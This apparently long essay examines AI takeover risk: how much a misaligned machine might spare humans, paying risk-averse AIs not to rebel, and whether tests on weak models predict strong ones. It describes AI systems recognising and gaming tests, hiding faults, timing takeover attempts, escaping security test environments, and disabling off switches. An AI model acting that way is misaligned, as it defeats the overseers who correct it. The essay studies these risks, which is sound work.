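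Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned machines seized effectively all power, about half of all people would die, with a 25% chance that everyone would. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the machines would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 30% chance that this motive would have a weight above a thousandth. He attributes 15 percentage points of the extinction risk to industrial expansion, about 5 to killings during the takeover, and about 4 to machines that actively want people dead or remade. He calls these Redwood Research notes low-effort and very speculative. A reader who accepted their general framework still couldn't go above a 10% to 15% chance that the machines would care even slightly about people, which would make extinction far more likely.

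### Goals that a small share can satisfy

How much a machine must care about people to leave them something also depends on its other goals. In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider giving 99.99% of all resources to digital minds that turn resources into well-being very efficiently, and 0.01% to people. Someone who wants the largest total of well-being would get about 99.99% of the best possible result. By ordinary human standards, the split might be more than 90% as good as people keeping everything, because the total would be so large that 0.01% of it would still be a great deal.

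The same split can be applied to people and a machine that values resources linearly, meaning that each extra galaxy is worth as much to it as the last. Suppose a share s of the universe is worth s/(s + 0.001%) to people. If the machine takes 99.99% of the universe, it gets 99.99% of the value it would get from having everything, and people get about 91% of theirs. If they fought for everything with even chances, each side would expect only about 50%, so both should prefer to share. But if the machine were 99.999% sure to win, it would do slightly better by fighting. People can insist on this tiny share only while they still have some chance of stopping the machine.

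A satiable goal is one that a small amount of resources nearly satisfies. The table gives the smallest guaranteed share of the universe that each machine would accept instead of trying to seize everything. It assumes that the machine's goal follows the same curve as the people's and that a failed attempt would leave the machine with nothing.

| Chance of seizing everything | Machine with a linear goal | Machine with a satiable goal |
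|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.009% |
| 99% | 99% | about 0.1% |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | about 9% |

People could satisfy the second machine by giving up very little, unless it was almost certain to win. After a victory, its satiable goal would still give it no reason to spare anyone, since even the last galaxy would add some value. But that galaxy would add so little that much weaker concern for people would be enough to make the machine spare them. On this curve, a machine that gives up a billionth of the universe loses only about a hundred-thousandth as much value as a machine with a linear goal would.

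Yudkowsky doubts that AI companies will end up with such easily satisfied machines, because training on hard problems rewards persistence. In one security test, the software that OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the model started it itself and made it output the answer. Yudkowsky also expects at least one of a machine's many desires to have no limit. Even a machine that puts in little effort might build another that works hard on its behalf. These are reasons to expect ambitious machines by default, but they are weaker if designers deliberately train a machine to value resources less as it gets more of them.

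### Paying a machine not to rebel

In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose building AIs that would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, whatever they wanted the money for. If such an AI were misaligned, people could pay it for its work and let it spend the money on its own goals, subject to some vetting, so that it would have something to lose by rebelling.

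They recommend constant absolute risk aversion, in which wealth of w dollars has utility

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw).

Their main example uses α = 0.01. Utility never exceeds 1, so the whole universe is worth little more to this AI than a few hundred dollars. Let p be its estimate of the chance that a rebellion would succeed, and q its estimate of the chance that people would pay as promised. If failure leaves it with nothing, it prefers to cooperate when

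q × (1 − e^(−αx)) > p,

where x is the payment. With p = 50% and q = 51%, an offer of $394 is enough. If the AI discounts future money at 10% a year, this amounts to a wage of about 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral AI with the same chance of success would want more than half the universe. It would probably not believe such an offer, and the payment could put it in a position to seize the rest.

The AI can also be too cautious. If it were far more risk-averse, it might steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of working for a 51% chance of $394. But α could be 10,000 times smaller than in the main example, making the AI less risk-averse, and an offer of about $3.94 million would still be enough. Thornley and MacAskill therefore think a wide range of risk aversion would work, and they think risk aversion is easy to reward accurately. But designers cannot safely train a machine on real chances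 to take over the world, so they would have to hope that what it learned from small gambles carried over.

These deals depend much more on trust than on the size of the payment. If the AI thinks it has a 50% chance of rebelling successfully, raising its confidence that it will be paid from 51% to 90% cuts the necessary offer from $394 to about $81. If its confidence falls to 50%, no offer is large enough, because even a fortune has a utility below 1.

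A machine would have good reasons to doubt a promise, because the people who make the promise control much of what the machine sees and may be able to retrain it or switch it off once it has done the work. Thornley and MacAskill expect a machine to hesitate to rebel because any apparent chance to take over might be a test. But it could suspect that an offer of payment was a test too. They suggest that companies make public commitments and build up a long record of keeping small promises. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill also called for institutions that would let people make credible contracts with AIs. A record of keeping small promises is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that a company would keep its word when much more was at stake.

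The machine also has to think it is more likely to be paid than to succeed in a rebellion. A machine that was 99.9% sure of winning would not cooperate if it was only 99% sure of being paid. *Risk-Averse AIs* therefore recommends making deals earlier, with less powerful machines that might reveal their own misalignment or help to align their successors. Even these machines might be too capable for people to check easily whether their work was honest.

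Risk aversion could even encourage rebellion if a machine feared a rival. Suppose another company's AI is about to destroy everything, and a risk-averse machine can either give people honest advice, which has a 1% chance of preventing this, or escape and deal with the rival itself, which has a 50% chance. Thornley replies that the machine might still choose honest advice, because it could first "bank" some gains, for example by making the paperclips it wants before the disaster, and would then have less to lose. With these odds, honest advice is the better choice if the machine has at least a 49.5% chance of banking enough. A machine that wanted something it couldn't secure in advance would not have this reason to stay.

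### What survival on these terms would preserve

Being spared by a machine that has already won would leave people with much less than a successful deal with one they can still resist, which would keep them in charge of most of the future. If spared, they might keep their lives, families and friendships, and perhaps a habitable Earth, but they could not stop the machine from changing its mind. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a machine's slight concern for people would probably not last once it began to reflect on and modify itself.

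Survival might also be temporary. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* did not count it as killing if a machine let everyone live out a normal lifespan and then let civilisation end. Another thought a machine might respect the boundaries of existing beings but have no goal of creating more. Such a machine could spare everyone alive and still end humanity by preventing people from having children.

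People disagree about how much would be lost if a machine spared humanity but took the rest of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares describe confining humanity to a "terrarium" as a tragedy, because people could have filled the stars with love and laughter. Another participant in the 2023 discussion argued that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares suspects that they would change their minds if they thought about it longer.

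## Whether protection can be checked while the machine is still weak

Designers want to test their protections on weaker machines before building a superintelligence, while a failure would do little harm and they could still correct it. They can rely on such tests only if a weak machine's behaviour is a good guide to a strong one's.

### Designs that fail only later

Yudkowsky's 2008 objection to rewarding a machine for smiles was one case of a more general argument, that many bad designs work during an AI's subhuman stage and fail only later. The general argument has five steps:

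1. A design relies on links that hold in ordinary life, such as the link between pleasing people and making them smile.
2. These links break only in unusual conditions, for example when someone can manufacture smiles directly.
3. Such conditions rarely arise by themselves, and a weak machine cannot create them.
4. The designers therefore never see the links break, and the design passes its tests.
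5. A strong machine can create the conditions, and will do so if this raises its score.

Once the machine is powerful, it may be able to prevent anyone from correcting it. Yudkowsky criticised developers who planned to test for problems and fix any they found.

The third step is true of some failures but not others. Molecular smiley faces require nanotechnology, but Yudkowsky's first objection to Hibbard, in 2003, also mentioned a euphoria drug, which a fairly weak machine with access to a pharmacy might find. Language models have already learned to flatter and mislead users who rewarded them for it. Designers can therefore expect to see some failures early, but the argument concerns those that require more power than any machine they have tested has.

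In 2008 Yudkowsky hoped to rely on proof instead of tests. The economist Robin Hanson had noted that nations, charities and parents only partly succeed in getting their successors to keep their values. Yudkowsky replied that an AI's programmers control every initial 1 and 0, so they could prove that the program had some property and would keep it while modifying itself. Nobody has such a proof for today's AIs, which are networks of billions of numbers set by training, and developers mostly rely on tests.

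### Three ways a test can mislead

Imagine a machine that looks after a care home and has the goal of keeping the residents content. It passes a year of tests, but it could still go on to harm residents, for any of these reasons:

- The harmful option is not yet available. The machine would sedate the residents, but during the tests it has no access to sedatives.
- The situation later differs from the test. The first residents complain when the machine neglects them, so it looks after them well. It later takes charge of people with severe dementia, who cannot complain.
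- The machine recognises the test. It sedates residents on most days and stops when inspectors visit.

A machine can fail in the first two ways without hiding anything. To fail in the third, it must distinguish tests from ordinary use, but this need not take much intelligence. In 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

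The remedies differ too. The company could leave harmless pills labelled as sedatives within the machine's reach to see what it does when it believes it has the option. The company could also run trials with a wider range of residents. Neither would help much if the machine worked out that the pills were fake or that the new residents were part of a trial. The company would then need more realistic tests or some way to inspect the machine's reasoning.

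### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in *A Closer Look at Before and After* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book. Before is the period when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist its makers' corrections, and After is the period when one or more superintelligences could kill everyone if they preferred to. Developers have to align the AI Before, and the alignment has to hold After, in conditions where they could never test it. In his review of the book, Steven Adler gives one reason they might not get a second chance. A misaligned superintelligence could copy itself across the internet, and nobody could then unplug it.

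The 2008 argument was mainly about what a machine can do. The restatement is also about what the machine believes it can do. Suppose someone is considering making a colleague called Bob dictator of their country, and first tests him as mock dictator of their town. Bob may behave well because the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

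Developers could trick a weak AI into believing that it had a decisive advantage, then train it not to use that advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on an AI that is easy to fool. They also think that being told about a weapon is different from building one and understanding it in detail. Developers might instead read the AI's mind and predict what it would think if it had a real chance to take over. But they would need a theory of how its mind works, which nobody would have tested on a superintelligence.

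Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions in a thousand areas but fails near the speed of light. The only early warnings were small anomalies, such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. They accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try when they have a strong theory, but they don't think AI researchers have one.

The argument shows that there will be an untested step, but not how likely that step is to fail. Newton's theory was good enough to send people to the Moon, though nobody had been there to test it. A commenter in the discussion of *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* (2025) similarly noted that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. How worrying the step is depends partly on how much people learn beforehand. Lawfare lists what happens before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions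 the book leaves open.

### The case for gradual correction

One of Yudkowsky's readers predicted in 2008 that someone in 2025 with a subhuman AI would be much better placed to solve these problems than someone with only a human brain. Another reader asked what a subhuman AI could do to a superhuman one.

The *non review*, by OpenAI alignment researcher Boaz Barak, makes the fullest case that people will have many chances to correct their mistakes. AI capabilities have grown quickly but continuously so far, and different skills pass the human level at different times. Barak therefore expects no single moment when a helpful assistant turns into something that could destroy the world. He expects companies to release one model after another and give each a little more responsibility. In his version of the story, Bob starts as an intern, becomes a manager, then a real mayor, and only much later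 runs a country.

If models tend to pursue goals of their own, Barak expects people to notice. A model that hid its intentions completely would have to be perfect at hiding while it still made mistakes at everything else, and today's AIs aren't perfect at anything. There will also be many copies of each model, and rival models from other companies, so some would probably be caught. The failures would grow from privacy leaks to serious accidents long before one killed everyone, and developers would learn from each which methods keep working as models improve. People would also have AIs to help with defence and with research on controlling other AIs.

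A machine that improved itself could shorten this process. Barak considers a chain in which each model trains a more intelligent successor at half the cost. If training time also halves and the first model takes eight months, the fifth takes only about two weeks, which would leave people little time to learn from its mistakes. Barak thinks such a chain is unlikely, because better chips and data centres take time to build, but his case depends heavily on that slower pace.

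Barak disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether there will be warnings, but he does not claim that AI will be safe by default. He thinks current alignment methods will need replacing, and writes that "humanity is still perfectly capable of blowing all its shots".

### Whether a dangerous machine would give a warning

Several commenters replied that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would wait. Suppose it has a 10% chance of taking over now, and a later model will have a 90% chance. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that the later model will share its goals, waiting gives it a 4.5% chance of getting what it wants. That is less than 10%, so it should try now, and people will probably get a warning. If it thinks there is a 50% chance, waiting gives it 45%, so it should wait.

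Barak thinks it unlikely that a model would both care only about taking over the world and see future models as its allies. That seems reasonable for models from rival companies, but it is less clear for successive models from one company, since an earlier model may help train the next and pass on its goals.

Copies of one model tend to reason alike, so if waiting is the best plan for one of them, it is probably the best plan for all. Having many copies therefore helps less than it would if they acted independently. If each of a thousand copies independently had a 1% chance of giving itself away, at least one almost certainly would.

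One commenter imagined an AI whose chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and which will try once the chance reaches 23%. Nothing looks wrong on day 22. If its makers could fool it into overestimating its chance by five points, it would try on day 18, when its real chance was 18%. They would probably survive and be able to study the attempt. They would still have to find a way to stop it from trying when its chance was higher, and test the fix on a machine that might be harder to fool.

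If developers train models not to misbehave in the ways they have seen, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls whether or not the training removes the cause. Another commenter wanted failures on safety tests brought close to zero before anyone built stronger models, but accepted that even this would not show the harder problem was solved.

If value is fragile, a machine could keep exactly the same values as it grows more powerful and still cause a disaster. One commenter explained that values close enough to people's to make a weak machine helpful might not be close enough once the machine could take over.

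*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) provides some direct evidence on whether weaker AIs can supervise stronger ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. With their best method, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, far better than its supervisor. Results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, where simple training usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap between the weak model and a strong one trained on good labels. Predicting preferences is the more relevant task for alignment, and the experiment didn't include a strong model that was trying to mislead its supervisor, so it gives Barak only limited support.

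### Sudden failures in simulations

Barak's case would be weaker if failures often arrived suddenly as machines improved. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) looked for sudden failures in four simulations. Their agents controlled cars on a motorway, set social-distancing rules in an epidemic, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or played the Atari game *Riverraid*. They wrote nine proxy rewards. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the right thing badly, and one measured traffic on only part of the road. They trained networks of different sizes on each proxy and also recorded the true reward. The largest networks were between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest.

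In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of these (three in traffic and one in the epidemic), the true reward fell sharply once the network passed a certain size. The agent's behaviour usually changed qualitatively at the same point.

In one traffic case, people wanted short journeys, but the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Cars controlled by smaller networks joined the motorway and slowed the others slightly, while those controlled by larger networks stopped on the slip road and stayed there. An invented example with 20 cars shows how stopping can raise the average. If the agent's car joins, all 20 might travel at 28 metres per second. If it stops, the other 19 can travel at 30, which raises the average to 28.5 even though the passengers in the stopped car never arrive.

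In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues checked, the proxy and the true reward were still positively correlated, so a designer who looked only at the correlation would have seen little cause for concern. The researchers also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen bad agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%. The detectors scored between 45% and 89%, and each fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. Each task included only 10 to 23 agents, so these figures are rough.

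This is good evidence that a trend among weaker agents can fail to predict what a stronger one will do. It is weaker evidence for the 2008 argument, because the small networks also had the harmful option of stopping their cars but had not learned to use it. The failures were also easy to see once they happened, and the researchers could have changed the reward, so Barak's way of working would have coped with all of them.

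The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) says that proxy and true reward commonly diverge in sharp transitions. The divergence is not always sharp, though. When Gao and colleagues optimised language models against learned reward models, the true score rose and then fell along a smooth curve.

Smooth progress in a skill can produce a sudden change in what a machine achieves. Suppose a takeover requires 50 steps, all of which must succeed. A machine that gets each step right 90% of the time has about a 0.5% chance of completing them all. At 99% its chance is about 61%, and at 99.9% about 95%. The change would be less abrupt for machines that can recover from mistakes. But someone who had seen only failed takeovers could easily misjudge how close the next machine was to success.

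### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, can make test results hard to interpret. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 tests, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested, and it took fewer covert actions when it was more aware of this. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

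Models have become better at recognising tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% later. They also measured the ability directly by showing 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations or coding sessions, and asking each model questions about where the records came from. They selected up to five questions for each model, because a question that worked well for one model could be nearly useless for another.

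The models' AUROC scores ranged from 76% to 89%. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Li and colleagues asked the models whether a record was a test, so the results don't show whether models consider this unprompted or act on it. Differences in format may also have helped the models, since about 24% of the test records showed an agent using tools, compared with 44% of the real ones. The models also consistently found conversations written by Claude more realistic than those written by other AIs, which Li and colleagues could only partly correct for.

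A model that does not mention a test may still have noticed it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six openly available models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They told each model in a prompt that it was talking to either a real user or an evaluator, and compared its internal activity in the two cases. The difference gave them a direction in the network, which they used to separate real chats from questions in an honesty test. At the best layer, this method had an AUROC above 70% in all six models. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that it knew about the test.

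The internal signal also hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed a model's activity towards the evaluator side, the model mentioned being tested more often, so the direction has some effect on what models write. However, part of what the direction detects may be the style of test questions, which differ a lot from ordinary chats.

Evaluation awareness can make a good result much less reassuring. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous tendency, and safe models always pass. If the test catches 80% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. If most of the dangerous models recognise the test and it catches only 20% of them, the chance falls only to about 8%. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that refused to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so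 often said it was being tested.

A model that behaves differently when it notices a test is not necessarily waiting for a chance to take over. It may behave better because the test reminds it of the rules, or worse because it thinks nothing in a simulation matters. According to Li and colleagues, several studies found that changing the internal activity connected with test awareness changed models' safety-relevant behaviour. Evaluators can use this method to check what a model does when it is less aware of the test. But they would have to trust that the method still worked on a much more capable model, which is the untested theory that Yudkowsky and Soares warn about.

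### The incidents and release decisions of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had got out of their security test settings and attacked real organisations. Barak would have predicted failures like these. The models could not take over the world, people noticed the failures, and OpenAI paused some of its training while it strengthened its safeguards.

The incidents are also a reason not to rely on tests, because a test is safe only if it contains the machine, and these did not. OpenAI says that another agent got past limits on its internet access during training in September, after the company had tightened its controls. The company could learn from these failures because they were visible, but one round of corrections did not prevent another.

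Later that month, Reuters reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what people had authorised it to do. This is fairly strong evidence that a company can find a fault before release and act on it even when doing so is expensive. By contrast, OpenAI acted on the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 only after releasing it.

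Neither case shows how many faults the tests missed. A model's makers have a reason to hold it back if it fails openly, and to release it if it passes by behaving well only during tests. If companies choose models by their test results, they could therefore mistake a model that is better at hiding its faults for one that is better aligned.

### Checking whether one thing is safe

Designers can test whether a machine protects a particular thing much more easily than whether it protects everything. Suppose the designers of the town's machine, which counts food and ignores medicine, add a rule to protect the medicine. They know what a failure would look like, so they can let the machine exchange medicine for larger and larger amounts of food and see whether it ever does. They can also remove some medicine themselves to check that their monitoring detects the loss. They can't run these tests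 for something they haven't thought of, because they wouldn't recognise its loss as a failure.

If the machine leaves the medicine alone in 3,000 independent trials, the testers can be about 95% confident that it would take some in fewer than one case in a thousand. That rate may still be too high, because a machine that faced the same choice 10,000 times a day could take medicine up to about ten times a day. The figure also applies only to situations like those in the trials, and only if the machine behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

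Repeating the trials on each new machine could give the designers an early warning, for example if one machine gives up a unit of medicine for 100 units of food and the next does so for 50. A steady exchange rate would be less informative, because the larger networks in the traffic simulation changed their behaviour abruptly.

Protection is also easier to check for some things than for others. Counting boxes of medicine is easy, but a capable machine might fill the boxes with sugar pills, so the designers would need to test the contents. Freedom or friendship would be far harder to check. A machine barred from taking medicine may take resources from schools instead, and no number of trials that track only medicine would reveal this.

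The most useful thing to protect may be people's ability to correct the machine or switch it off, because they could then deal with other omissions as they found them. Designers can test this protection early by giving a machine chances to disable its off switch or resist a change to its goal. But a weak machine that expects to be caught has a good reason to leave the switch alone, even if it would disable the switch when it expected to succeed.
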